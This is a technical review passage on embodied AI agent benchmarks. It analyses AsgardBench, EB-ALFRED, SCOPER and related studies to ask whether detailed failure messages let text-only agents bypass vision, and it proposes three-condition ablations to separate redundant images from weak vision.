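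A more recent agent, described in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses both images and feedback. First, a model that processes images explores the room and proposes facts, such as that an apple is inside the fridge. Each action during exploration returns a new image and a success/failure signal, with a short error message if the action failed. A planner then uses the confirmed facts to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

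The agent accepts the model's report of where an object is only after confirming it through consistent views from several positions or a successful physical interaction, such as briefly picking the object up and putting it back. The outcome of an action can therefore confirm or correct what the agent saw. Albinhassan and colleagues report success rates of 90.3% to 97.8% on ALFWorld and 94.5% to 99.5% on VirtualHome, using open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, the agent with the smallest model scored 63.4 points higher than a 27-billion-parameter model that chose its actions directly from images.

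These scores don't measure visual recognition alone, because the agent can test uncertain observations by acting on them. Sight still matters, since most of the remaining failures arose while the agent was gathering facts about the scene, and the planner can't make up for an object the agent never noticed. A successful pickup confirms a location the agent had to propose first, whereas LoTa-Bench's message about the apple supplies the location unprompted.

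### The combination that is missing

If failure messages replace looking, removing them should do more damage to an agent without images than to one with images. Testing this requires running the same agent on the same tasks under all four combinations of images and feedback. For GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED's base tasks, Yang and colleagues provide three of the four success rates:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
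|---|---|---|
| With images | 64% | 54% |
| Without images | 62% | Not tested |

Removing the images lowered the score by 2 points, and removing the feedback lowered it by 10. If the two helped independently, removing both should give about 52% in the empty cell. A much lower figure would suggest that each had been making up for the absence of the other. A figure near 52% would suggest that the images contributed little to these tasks even when the agent had no messages to rely on. With 50 tasks, however, only a large difference would be convincing.

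The other experiments have similar gaps. LoTa-Bench never gave its planners images, and VisGym still gave its agents images when it removed the feedback. None of the three experiments compares a bare success/failure signal with a detailed message, so they can't show how much an agent gains from knowing why an action failed beyond knowing that it failed. AsgardBench varies both the images and the detail of the feedback on the same household tasks.

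## AsgardBench: failure messages tested with and without images

AsgardBench, which Microsoft Research released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can revise a household plan in response to what it sees. Tupini and colleagues ran six models on the same 108 tasks, with and without images, at each of three levels of feedback: none, a success/failure signal, and a message that also gives the reason for a failure. The comparison shows how much a detailed message helps an agent with images and an agent without them.

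### One instruction, many correct plans

The benchmark runs in the AI2-THOR simulator, and 102 of the 108 tasks take place in kitchens. The 12 task types include frying a potato slice, putting away dishes, and setting a table with coffee and toast. The largest type, with 27 tasks, is slicing a lettuce, apple or tomato and putting a piece in a dish.

The team varied the starting state of the room so that the same instruction can require different actions. They moved objects, changed the contents of the sink, and made some dishes dirty. A mug may be empty or already contain coffee. On the project page, Tupini and colleagues chart 92 configurations of one coffee task.

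The agent never has to navigate. As in EB-ALFRED, a "find" command takes it straight to an object, and "put" automatically chooses a cabinet or counter with enough room. The agent still has to work out what state the object is in and what to do with it.

To make sure every task has a solution, the team had a program with complete knowledge of the scene attempt each one and discarded those it couldn't finish. They also removed duplicate objects, several faulty rooms, and a pepper shaker that looks almost the same as the salt shaker. They put the objects needed for each task on visible surfaces, never inside closed drawers or fridges.

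This check doesn't prove that the images show enough to solve the task, because the program read which plates were dirty from the simulator's records. *SCOPER* provides much better evidence that its images are sufficient, because ten people attempted every task through the same interface as the models and succeeded 95.4% of the time.

An attempt succeeds when the agent meets all the task's goals. In a kitchen, the agent must also leave the fridge and microwave closed and the faucet and the other appliances off. A program checks the goals after every action and ends the attempt as soon as they are all met, so the agent never has to recognize that it has finished. This helps a text-only agent, which can't inspect the result. In *SCOPER*, where the agent must decide when to stop, ending attempts automatically would have raised success rates by up to 9 to 12 points, depending on the model, even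 when the agent had images.

### The dirty mug

In one example, the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, wash the mug and put it away. It first plans to find the mug and take it to the coffee machine. Then it sees that the mug is dirty, so it adds washing it to the start of its plan. At the sink, it sees a wine bottle and a potato. The faucet won't turn on while there is food or cutlery in the sink, so the agent has to clear the sink before it can wash the mug.

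At each turn, the agent writes all the remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the first. The agent then gets new images and its previous plan, which it can keep or change. An agent with images therefore can't complete 20 actions from a single picture, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in EB-ALFRED.

An agent without images can discover some of these facts by trial. If it succeeds in drinking from the mug, it learns that the mug contained coffee. It can also wash the mug without knowing whether it is dirty. The sink is harder. If the faucet doesn't turn on, the agent can infer that something is blocking it, but it has to guess which object by trying to pick them up one at a time.

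Such guessing uses up steps. An agent gets one and a half times the number of steps in the known solution, with a minimum of 15. If it keeps using new objects or completing new goals, it gets up to twice the number, with a minimum of 20. Washing a dish takes about ten actions, so on a task with a 20-step solution, an agent would have enough steps for one unnecessary wash and possibly a second. An attempt also ends after ten impossible actions in a row, or when the agent repeats an action or sequence of actions more than eight times.

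### What the prompt contains

An agent with images receives two at each turn, one from before its last action and one from after it. Both kinds of agent also receive a long text prompt, which contains:

- the instruction, the 12 available commands and three worked examples;
- the names of the objects in the room (42 in the printed example), without their locations or states;
- detailed rules about the simulated world, such as that dishes belong in a cabinet and that washing requires a sponge;
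- the history of the agent's actions, with whatever feedback the experiment allows;
- the agent's previous plan and a short list of notes it wrote for itself.

In a summary on Microsoft's website, Tupini and colleagues say the runs without images use "text-only descriptions of the scene". But according to their project page, agents receive no such descriptions, and the printed prompt contains only the object names. The experiment is therefore an image ablation.

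The action history differs between the three feedback conditions. If the agent tries to wash a mug that isn't in the sink, the history without feedback shows only the attempted action. The signal adds "Failure", and detailed feedback also adds the reason, "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean."

That message repeats a rule already in the prompt. The other failure message that Tupini and colleagues print, "Cannot pick up Egg as it is not visible", describes the agent's current view. Neither gives an object's location, unlike LoTa-Bench's message about the apple in the fridge. AsgardBench may therefore underestimate how well failure messages can replace images in benchmarks where the messages give more information. It also never hides the objects a task requires, so it doesn't test the case where a message naming a container would help most.

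### Success rates under all the conditions

The results below are percentages of the 108 tasks. A dash marks a combination that the team left out because of its cost.

| Model | Images, no feedback | Images, signal | Images, reasons | Text-only, no feedback | Text-only, signal | Text-only, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
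| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

With the ordinary success/failure signal, images more than doubled the success rates of the seven strongest models. The two weakest did no better with images than without.

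Detailed messages raised the score of every text-only agent that received them. Averaged over the six models, text-only success was 5.5% without feedback, 10.5% when agents were told only that an action had failed, and 21.4% when they were also told why. Giving the reason added about 11 points. When the same models had images, it added about half as much, raising average success from 28.1% to 33.6%.

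### How much of the lost performance the messages recover

One way to measure how far messages replace images is to ask what share of the performance lost without images they restore:

R = (T_reasons − T_signal) / (I_signal − T_signal).

Here T is a model's success rate without images, and I is its success rate with them. For Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, removing the images lowers the success rate by 46.9 points, and detailed failure messages restore 19.5 of those points, or 42%. The messages restore 25% of the loss for GLM-4.6V, 23% for GPT-4o, and 132%, more than the whole loss, for Qwen3-VL-235B.

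Tupini and colleagues correctly report that text-only Qwen, Mistral and Maverick agents given detailed messages score at least as high as the same models given images and the ordinary signal. Only Qwen's result is good evidence that messages can replace sight, because images did not improve Mistral's or Maverick's scores under the ordinary signal.

Qwen's results also show how much the choice of feedback can affect an image ablation. With the bare signal, Qwen solved 32.4% of tasks with images and 13.9% without. With detailed messages, it solved 35.2% with images and 38.3% without. A researcher who tested Qwen only with detailed messages would conclude that these tasks don't require vision, although images more than double its score when it receives only the bare signal.

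Kimi's results are less extreme. Detailed messages shrank the gap between its scores with and without images from 47 points to 25, so the images still gave it information that the messages did not.

### Messages also help agents that can see

If detailed messages only replaced missing visual information, they should barely help an agent that already has the images. The table shows the effect of adding failure reasons to the signal, in percentage points. The 95% margins use the same formula as those for EmbodiedBench, with n = 108.

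| Model | Change without images | Margin | Change with images | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | +19.5 | ±12.1 | −2.4 | ±12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +24.4 | ±11.3 | +2.8 | ±12.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | +5.6 | ±8.3 | +5.5 | ±12.6 |
| GPT-4o | +4.4 | ±6.5 | +17.8 | ±12.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | +9.0 | ±8.7 | +4.4 | ±7.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | +2.8 | ±7.3 | +5.3 | ±7.4 |

The reasons in the failure messages helped Kimi and Qwen greatly without images but made no clear difference with images, as one would expect if the messages substitute for sight. For each model, the two effects differ by about 22 points, which exceeds the difference's margin of error of about 17.

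GPT-4o shows the reverse. Detailed messages raised its success rate with images from 23.4% to 41.2% but helped little without images. Tupini and colleagues report that weaker models often tried to pick up one object while already holding another. A message that the agent's hand is full corrects this mistake. GPT-4o apparently needed the images to make progress and the messages to stop repeating such errors.

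Some of the gain in the text-only runs could also come from reminding the agent of rules it forgot. A message that the mug must be in the sink helps such an agent whether or not it can see the mug. Only part of the 11-point average gain therefore comes from the messages replacing sight.

GPT-4o's scores also make it unlikely that failure messages alone explain its success on EB-ALFRED, where it completed 58% of tasks without images. On AsgardBench without images, it completed 8.6% of tasks with detailed messages and none with no feedback. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the lower score is that AsgardBench varies the state of dishes and sinks, so the agent can't rely on the same routine each time.

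### Where the data are thin

With 108 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of four to five points. The text-only gains for Kimi and Qwen are well beyond their 95% margins, and Mistral's is just beyond its margin. Each of the other three gains is small enough to be due to chance. But all six text-only scores rose, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each were equally likely to rise or fall. With images, only GPT-4o's gain exceeds its margin.

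The team also found that scores varied between runs of the same model, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness in its output. They report the median of several runs for every model except GPT-5.2, which they ran once. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of this variation but can't remove the uncertainty from having only 108 tasks.

Tupini and colleagues write that detailed feedback raises performance "across all models". This holds for all six text-only agents, but Kimi's score with images fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. There is therefore no evidence that the messages helped Kimi, the strongest model tested with both images and detailed messages, although the drop is too small to show that they did harm.

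Three models scored higher than Kimi (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2), but none of them received detailed messages. In the Microsoft summary, Tupini and colleagues write that the strongest vision-capable models still do better than text-only agents that receive detailed feedback. Their evidence is mainly Kimi's results. The paper also cites GPT-4o, but that model came seventh of the nine.

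The claim is probably still right. Without images, the top three models would have to gain 37 to 46 points from detailed messages to match their scores with images, and no model in the experiment gained more than 24. But these models may be better than Kimi at using error messages, so the claim can only be confirmed by testing them.

### What a text-only score of 36% means

Without images and with only a success/failure signal as feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 39 of the 108 tasks (36%), almost half as many as it solved with images. It also scored higher than five of the nine models did with images, although its leads over Qwen and GLM are within the margin of error. A score of 36% on AsgardBench is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent can see.

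Some tasks depend little on the images. Cleaning the mirror and turning on the television, which account for three tasks each, have no listed variations except in where objects are. In other tasks, the dishes are already clean, so the most obvious plan works. The rules and worked examples then supply much of the routine, including steps an agent might not guess from general household knowledge, such as holding the sponge while washing a dish.

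Kimi solved 14.2% of the tasks with neither images nor feedback, when all it could learn about the room was the names of the objects. Adding the signal raised this to 21.9%. The team didn't run Claude without feedback, so nobody knows how much of its 36.1% depended on feedback.

The rules also make the signal more informative. For example, an agent can't put food on a dirty plate, so if it is holding a slice of toast in front of a plate and the "put" command fails, it can infer that the plate is probably dirty. The agent is also prompted to consider which rule a failed action broke. A model that reasons well can therefore reconstruct some of the detailed messages from the bare signal, which may be one reason Claude and Gemini did so well without images.

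Agents don't always make such inferences. In one attempt for which the team published the prompt, the agent tried to drink from a mug five times and failed every time, although a worked example in the prompt explains that a failed attempt to drink probably means the mug is empty.

A text-only score can be much lower when a benchmark gives agents less information. With black images, GPT-6 Astra solved only 6.1% of the tasks on *SCOPER*, where the only text agents receive after an action is a message that the command has finished, even if the simulator rejected it.

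### Help with reading the images

AsgardBench also makes its images easier to interpret. AI2-THOR shows a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, where even a person can mistake it for something resting on the counter, so AsgardBench adds a translucent hand. It also separates the pieces of sliced food, because a sliced loaf otherwise looks almost the same as a whole one.

The AsgardBench paper tested three aids by removing them one at a time: the hand, the image from before the last action, and the agent's notes to itself. The notes let an agent remember, for instance, that a plate is dirty after the agent has turned away to fetch a sponge. All scores in the table are for agents with images and the ordinary signal.

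| Model | All aids | No hand | No earlier image | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | – | 77.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | – | 78.7 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 24.1 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 |

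All six models did worse without the hand, even though the prompt in that condition explained that held objects would appear to float. GLM's score halved, a drop well outside its margin of error. The models evidently had trouble telling from an ordinary AI2-THOR image whether they were holding something.

The evidence that the earlier image helps is weaker than the paper suggests. Tupini and colleagues write that removing it consistently reduced performance, but four of the eight models scored higher without it, including Claude and Gemini. Every change is within its margin of error. Removing the notes lowered the scores of the three stronger models tested and raised those of the three weaker ones, but these changes could also be due to chance.

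Even with these aids, the models misread images. GPT-4o mistook reflections on a pan for flames and concluded the burner was on. GPT-5.2 decided it was holding a stool. Some changes are also hard to see, such as whether a toaster or microwave is running. This probably explains part of the drop when agents with images lost the success/failure signal. Kimi fell by 13.6 points, slightly more than its margin of 12.8.

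Tupini and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulator with controlled images can't represent the variety of real homes. They also note that requiring a complete plan at every turn may favor models that plan well over agents designed to choose one action at a time.

### Later benchmarks with less feedback

As of April 2026, the leaderboard that Tupini and colleagues maintain listed only the original nine models, so it doesn't show whether newer models depend less on detailed messages. The survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (November 2026) classifies AsgardBench as a test of "Visual Plan Adaptation".

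Other benchmarks, including *SCOPER* and VIGIL, have since made AsgardBench's strictest condition their default. *EmbodiExp* (2026), which tests agents on VIGIL and EmbodiedBench, describes VIGIL's agents as receiving images but no feedback on whether an action succeeded.

An experiment on *SCOPER* also helps explain why the bare signal matters to agents with images. Telling agents whether their last action had achieved its intended effect raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 points across ten models, while giving them the true states of all visible objects and the relations between them raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. This shows that agents with the relevant images can still benefit a great deal from being told whether an action worked. It doesn't prove that judging outcomes is harder for the models than recognizing objects, because the two kinds of help differ in how directly they bear on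 the task.

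## Redundant images, weak vision or legitimate feedback

Tupini and colleagues cite the strong text-only scores on ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench as evidence that agents can bypass sight on these benchmarks. An agent may score as well without images as with them because the tasks don't require sight, or because they do and the agent sees badly.

The images may be redundant. If the text and the model's knowledge of household routines already provide every fact the agent needs, even an agent with perfect vision would gain nothing from the images.

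Alternatively, the model's vision may be too weak. Suppose a task depends on whether a mug is dirty, and the image shows that it is, but the model can't detect the dirt. Removing the image then doesn't lower the model's score, although a better model would have used the image. In this case, the benchmark has exposed a fault in the model.

Images can also distract a model, so that it does worse with them than without. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in EmbodiedBench's low-level environments. Adding the two previous camera images lowered scores, especially in EB-Manipulation, and so did adding a second camera angle. Detection boxes helped in EB-Manipulation but hurt in EB-Navigation, perhaps because they covered parts of the scene the agent needed to navigate. If a model had merely failed to understand an extra image, its score would not have changed. However, the basic manipulation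 set has only 48 tasks, so chance may explain some of the drops.

### Three scores on the same tasks

An image ablation can't separate these explanations, because it provides only two scores. A third can, if the same model attempts the same tasks under three conditions:

- A is its success rate with text only.
- B is its success rate with the same text and the images.
- C is its success rate with the same text and, in place of the images, a perfect written description of what they show.

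B − A is the gain this model gets from the images, C − A is the gain it could get from perfect sight, and C − B is the loss from seeing imperfectly. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate how the scores would look in different cases.

| Invented case | A | B | C | B − A | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant images | 60 | 60 | 61 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak vision | 30 | 31 | 75 | 1 | 45 |
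| Distracting images | 60 | 48 | 61 | −12 | 1 |
| Useful images | 30 | 68 | 75 | 38 | 45 |
| Partial shortcut | 60 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Weak planner | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Redundant images and a partial shortcut produce the same A and B, so an image ablation can't distinguish them. Better vision would raise the model's score by one point if the images are redundant, but by 30 if there is a partial shortcut, because the text is enough for many of the tasks and the model's vision is too poor for the others. On a benchmark with a partial shortcut, a score of 90 would be evidence that a model can use the images, but a score of 60 doesn't indicate whether it can.

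The weak planner fails even with a perfect description. Its scores don't show whether the tasks require sight, because a more capable planner might succeed with the same description.

A simple model makes the relationship between the scores more precise. Suppose that a share q of the tasks each depend on one fact about the scene, and that the agent completes a task with probability s if it has the facts right. Without images it gets the fact right with probability g, by guessing or from the text. With images it does so with probability r. Then

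A = s[(1 − q) + qg], B = s[(1 − q) + qr], C = s,

and therefore

B − A = sq(r − g) and C − A = sq(1 − g).

Images are redundant if q is close to 0 or g is close to 1. Vision is too weak if r is no higher than g, and images distract if r is lower than g. Dividing the two differences gives (r − g)/(1 − g), the share of the possible benefit of sight that the model obtains. Planning skill cancels out of this ratio. The share is 38/45, or 84%, in the invented case of useful images and 2% in the case of weak vision. The ratio is meaningless when C is close to A, because there is little benefit to obtain.

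The description must contain only what the camera shows. If it mentions an apple inside a closed fridge, C − A will overstate the value of sight. The writer also shouldn't know the task, since a description that mentions only the one relevant mug has already picked out the object for the agent. Omissions cause the opposite error, because a poor description can be worse than an image that the model partly misreads. *General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting* (2025) studied a robot that explores buildings and answers questions about them. When the robot had a map of objects and written image descriptions but no images, it could still travel to particular places, but its answers became much less accurate.

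Researchers need C only when A and B are about equal. On AsgardBench, images more than doubled the success rates of the stronger models, so they were not redundant for those models. When C is needed, the sample must be large, because with 300 tasks and success rates near one half, the margin of error on each difference is about 8 points.

### Studies that come close to this design

For GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED, Yang and colleagues report A (58.0%) and B (56.3%) but not C, so redundant images and a partial shortcut both remain possible. The ALFWorld experiment with BUTLER and perfect detection gives approximate values for B and C but none for A.

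SCOPER includes all three conditions, with black images for A and captions for C, and every model scored higher in C than in A. But GPT-6 Astra wrote the captions, and any mistakes or omissions in them would make the C scores too low.

*VibePrevisBench* (2026) tests agents that write code to build animated scenes in the 3D program Blender. One experiment on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced every image returned to the agent with a text placeholder, which lowered its average score by 0.8 points over eight tasks. Another replaced the videos in five tasks with captions generated from ground-truth data about their events, cuts and camera movements. This raised the average score by 15.6 points and cut the cost per task from $1.94 to $0.47.

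The spread of the individual results gives 95% margins of about 5 points for the first change and 7 for the second, so the captions probably did help, despite the tiny sample. Subtracting one result from the other would be a mistake, however, because the tasks without images started from a script and the captioned tasks from a video, so the two groups probably depended on images to different degrees.

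*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu et al., 2026) kept the images and added a description. Its benchmark, NativeEmbodied, runs in AI2-THOR and lets agents choose how far to move and turn. In its three main types of task, the agent answers questions about a room, centers a crosshair on an object, or puts one object in or on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 31%, 3% and 20% of these tasks, respectively.

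Peng and colleagues conclude that advanced models already see well enough. Giving the model a true description of the objects in view didn't significantly improve its performance. The model did better at answering questions and moving objects when the researchers divided the task into steps or let it jump to any object it could see. In the crosshair task, a command that aimed the camera automatically helped most.

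That conclusion is too strong. In the simple model, C − B equals sq(1 − r), so a low s keeps the difference small even when vision is poor. If an agent could complete only 25% of the tasks with perfect information, and every task depended on a fact that it misread 26% of the time, correcting all those mistakes would raise its score by only 6.5 points. The experiment shows that other weaknesses held Claude back more on these tasks, but not that its vision would be good enough for an agent that could plan and move well.

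### How well models see and act

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BEAR*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Peng and colleagues. Their benchmark appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its 4,469 questions, based on images and videos, test 14 skills, such as pointing to an object, locating it relative to the viewer, and predicting the next action in a task. GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 52%, while five volunteers scored 89.4% on a smaller set of the same kinds of question.

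The team also sorted GPT-4o's errors by cause: 54.8% were perceptual, 22.4% were reasoning errors, and the rest were mixed. Six of the 14 skills consist of pointing to objects or drawing boxes around them, so the large share of perceptual errors is unsurprising. But perceptual errors also outnumbered reasoning errors in the questions about planning and spatial reasoning. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools for detecting objects, estimating depth and recording spatial relationships, its score rose by 9.12 points.

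Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of perception. On NativeEmbodied, GPT-4o scored 74% when it had to list the visible objects, their locations and what each was on or in. It succeeded in only 7.5% of tasks that required turning the camera to center a visible object. Peng and colleagues classify this second skill as alignment, whereas BEAR counts errors in locating an object as perceptual. GPT-4o could often recognize an object without being able to say precisely where it was.

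This weakness rarely matters on EB-ALFRED, where the "find" command takes the agent to the object. Only 4% of GPT-4o's errors there were perceptual, compared with 54.8% on BEAR. GPT-4o therefore had substantial visual weaknesses that rarely caused errors on EB-ALFRED, which is evidence that the images there are redundant. However, the two teams classified errors differently, and some of the errors classified as planning errors on EB-ALFRED may have been perceptual.

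More recent models still struggle when they have to act on what they see over a long task. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 307 tasks in 11 indoor and outdoor scenes. An agent might have to find a person, get instructions, inspect something elsewhere and report to someone else. Tools handle the details of movement, and the agent can make up to 100 decisions. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 67.43%, and GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, at 14.01%.

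The team then gave two models a complete written map of the scene along with the images. The margins in this table use the same formula as before.

| Model | Images | Images and full map | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.77% | 72.96% | +20.2 | ±7.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14.01% | 19.22% | +5.2 | ±5.9 |

Sol also needed 35 decisions per task instead of 54. The gain is close to C − B, but it overstates the effect of poor vision because the map includes places the agent hasn't visited yet, which would help even a person with perfect eyesight. Sharper images made little difference. Sol scored 55.05% at the lowest resolution, 52.77% at the standard one and 54.40% at the highest. Sol apparently lacked knowledge of the wider scene more than detail in the view in front of it. Across six models, Ji and colleagues found the lowest accuracy on steps that required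 memory or spatial understanding.

Robot control is harder still. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks for robot arms, walking robots, vehicles and drones. GPT-6 Astra completed 16 tasks (19.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13 (15.5%). Kimi K3 completed two, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one each. No model completed any of the other 63 tasks. Each model had one attempt per task, so Astra's three-task lead over Opus could easily be due to chance.

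The agents could do sophisticated visual work. In a block-stacking task, Opus wrote a program to separate the colors in the camera image, then moved the arm to work out the camera's geometry, but it ran out of its allowance for such work before finishing the stack. Astra, which at first estimated positions directly from the images, succeeded. In another task, Kimi reported that it had finished sweeping blocks, then spent its last 69 commands raising and lowering an empty arm. A low score on RobotWorld therefore doesn't imply poor vision, since an agent can also fail at control, timing or checking its own work. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest separating these causes with experiments that vary access to images, computation and control aids.

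### Do images matter more as models improve?

In the simple model, the benefit of images is sq(r − g), where q is the share of tasks that depend on a fact about the scene. The benefit grows as a model gets better at planning (s) and interpreting images (r), and shrinks as it gets better at guessing (g). With invented values and q = 0.8, a weak model with s = 0.3, r = 0.4 and g = 0.3 gains 2.4 points from images, while a strong model with s = 0.9, r = 0.9 and g = 0.5 gains 28.8 points, even though it guesses better. If q is only 0.1, the strong model gains 3.6 points.

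The results on AsgardBench and SCOPER follow this pattern, since the strongest models lost much more without images than the weakest did. In EmbodiedExploreGym, the stronger of the two models also gained more from the map. That experiment measures the value of scene information rather than the value of images, but a model must be able to use such information before images can help it.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) seems to show the reverse. Its text-only agents had to reach an object using only the object's distance and direction. In the setting seen during training, the 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 succeeded in 45.5% of attempts and the 9-billion-parameter version in 6.8%. At both sizes, agents with color and depth images did better than those without. The study suggests that sight becomes more important as a model's reasoning gets weaker.

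But the text in this experiment gave the target's position, which is most of what an agent would use images to find out, and the larger model made better use of this information. Stronger models can therefore make images look more valuable on tasks that depend on sight and less valuable on tasks where the text reveals the answer. A current model could make images look more or less valuable on EB-ALFRED, and results for two models from 2024 can't show which.

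### Feedback that a real robot could have

One objection to treating informative feedback as a defect is that real robots get feedback too. A gripper can sense that it closed on nothing, a contact sensor can register a collision, and a motor controller can return an error code. On this view, an agent that uses such signals well enough to manage without a camera has solved the task legitimately, and withholding them would make the benchmark less realistic.

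The objection is right about these signals, but not about everything a simulator can report. A message is legitimate feedback if the robot could have produced it from its own sensors and past observations. A robot can sense that its grasp failed, for example, but none of its sensors could detect that the apple is inside the closed fridge.

| Content of the feedback | Could a robot produce it? |
|---|---|
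| The gripper closed on nothing | Yes, from the position of its fingers |
| The hand is already full | Yes, from the gripper or its own history |
| Something is blocking the way | Yes, from a contact sensor |
| A kitchen island is blocking the way | Only by recognizing the island, which normally takes a camera |
| The egg is not visible | Only by looking for the egg |
| The apple is in the closed fridge | Only if it had seen the apple there before |

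The middle cases are awkward for a vision benchmark. A real robot could name the obstacle only after its vision system had recognized it. If the simulator supplies the name, it does the recognition that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Yang and colleagues applied a similar test when they designed EB-Navigation. They justify its valid/invalid signal as "feasible to obtain in real-world scenarios", although the message about the kitchen island gives more information than that. EB-Manipulation's feedback is also limited to valid or invalid, but EB-ALFRED, in the same benchmark, gives reasons for failure. This may be acceptable in a test of planning, but it makes EB-ALFRED's scores weaker evidence of visual ability.

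Memory complicates the test because a household robot that put an apple in the fridge yesterday would know where the apple is today. LoTa-Bench assumes that the agent has already learned the location of every object. Designers who want to make that assumption can supply a map of object locations at the start. The map is then an explicit part of the task, and the agent doesn't have to fail an action to learn where objects are.

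Even feedback limited to success or failure can reveal too much if the simulator bases it on facts a real robot would have to see. In AsgardBench, an agent can learn that a plate is dirty because the simulator refuses to put toast on it, whereas a real gripper would release the toast without any error.

Albinhassan and colleagues take a middle position by hiding the simulator's object states, its map of the scene and the list of permitted actions, but returning a short reason when an action fails. For example, an action "could not be grounded from this pose" if the simulator couldn't match it to an object from where the agent stood. The message doesn't include the object's location. Their own agent receives feedback only while it explores, whereas the agents they compare it with receive it after every step.

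RobotWorld's feedback includes how many steps of a command the robot completed and any errors, so an agent can tell a rejected command from one that ran without achieving its purpose. The agent has to check the new observations to find out whether, for example, a block is on the stack.

Legitimate feedback also leaves the agent with work to do. Ji and colleagues examined 35 tasks in which six models each failed an attempt to talk to a character and received an explicit failure signal. The two best models later got a reply they needed in 17 of the tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in eight.

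## Tests that detect a text-only shortcut

Designers can check a benchmark for text-only shortcuts before releasing it. The oldest check is the blind baseline, a model that attempts the tasks without receiving any images. Newer tests train such a model on the benchmark's own text, or change the images instead of removing them.

### Blind baselines

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) applied this check to Embodied Question Answering (EQA), a benchmark in which an agent explores a simulated house to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" The best agent at the time answered 53.6% of the test questions correctly when it started 10 steps from the object, 46.2% from 30 steps and 44.3% from 50. A lookup program that never entered the house scored 48.5% by finding the most similar question in the training set and giving that question's most common answer. A simple classifier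 that averaged the question's word vectors scored higher than the lookup program, but lower than the best agent starting from 10 steps away.

All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and some answers to each question were much more common than others. A program that always gave the most common answer in the whole dataset scored 17.2%, so designers who compared their agents only with that program would have missed the text-only shortcut.

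Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained existing models with one kind of input replaced by zeros. They tested EQA and IQUAD, a set of questions about rooms in AI2-THOR. IQUAD's designers had arranged the objects at random so that the question alone would give little clue to the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in unseen environments.

| Input | EQA | IQUAD |
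|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 19.8 | 41.7 |
| Language only | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Visual information only | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Both | 64.0 | 88.3 |

On EQA, language alone raised the score by 29 points over the most common answer. On IQUAD it added nothing. (The visual information for IQUAD was a complete map of the objects, so the 88.3% doesn't measure how well the model recognized them in images.)

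Thomason and colleagues recommend testing an agent without the images and, in a separate run, without the language. An agent that succeeds without the instruction is using a different shortcut. In a household benchmark, for example, it might guess the task from seeing a knife beside a tomato.

A language-only model can also outperform the full model because the full model learned poorly. Thomason and colleagues tested agents that follow written routes through photographed homes. In new homes, the language-only agent reached the goal in 22.1% of attempts and the full agent in 19.6%. When the agents were instead trained by acting on their own choices, the language-only agent reached the goal in 13.9% of attempts and the full agent in 21.8%. Both comparisons used the same tasks, so the first was not evidence that those tasks can be done without images.

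### Why an untrained blind run gives a lower bound

Designers now usually skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model without the images. If the model succeeds on half the tasks, the text is enough for about half of them, but a different text-only agent might still solve the tasks it fails. In ALFWorld's text game, for instance, an untrained seven-billion-parameter model solved 18.7% of the games in new rooms, while Chen and Chen's search script solved all of them.

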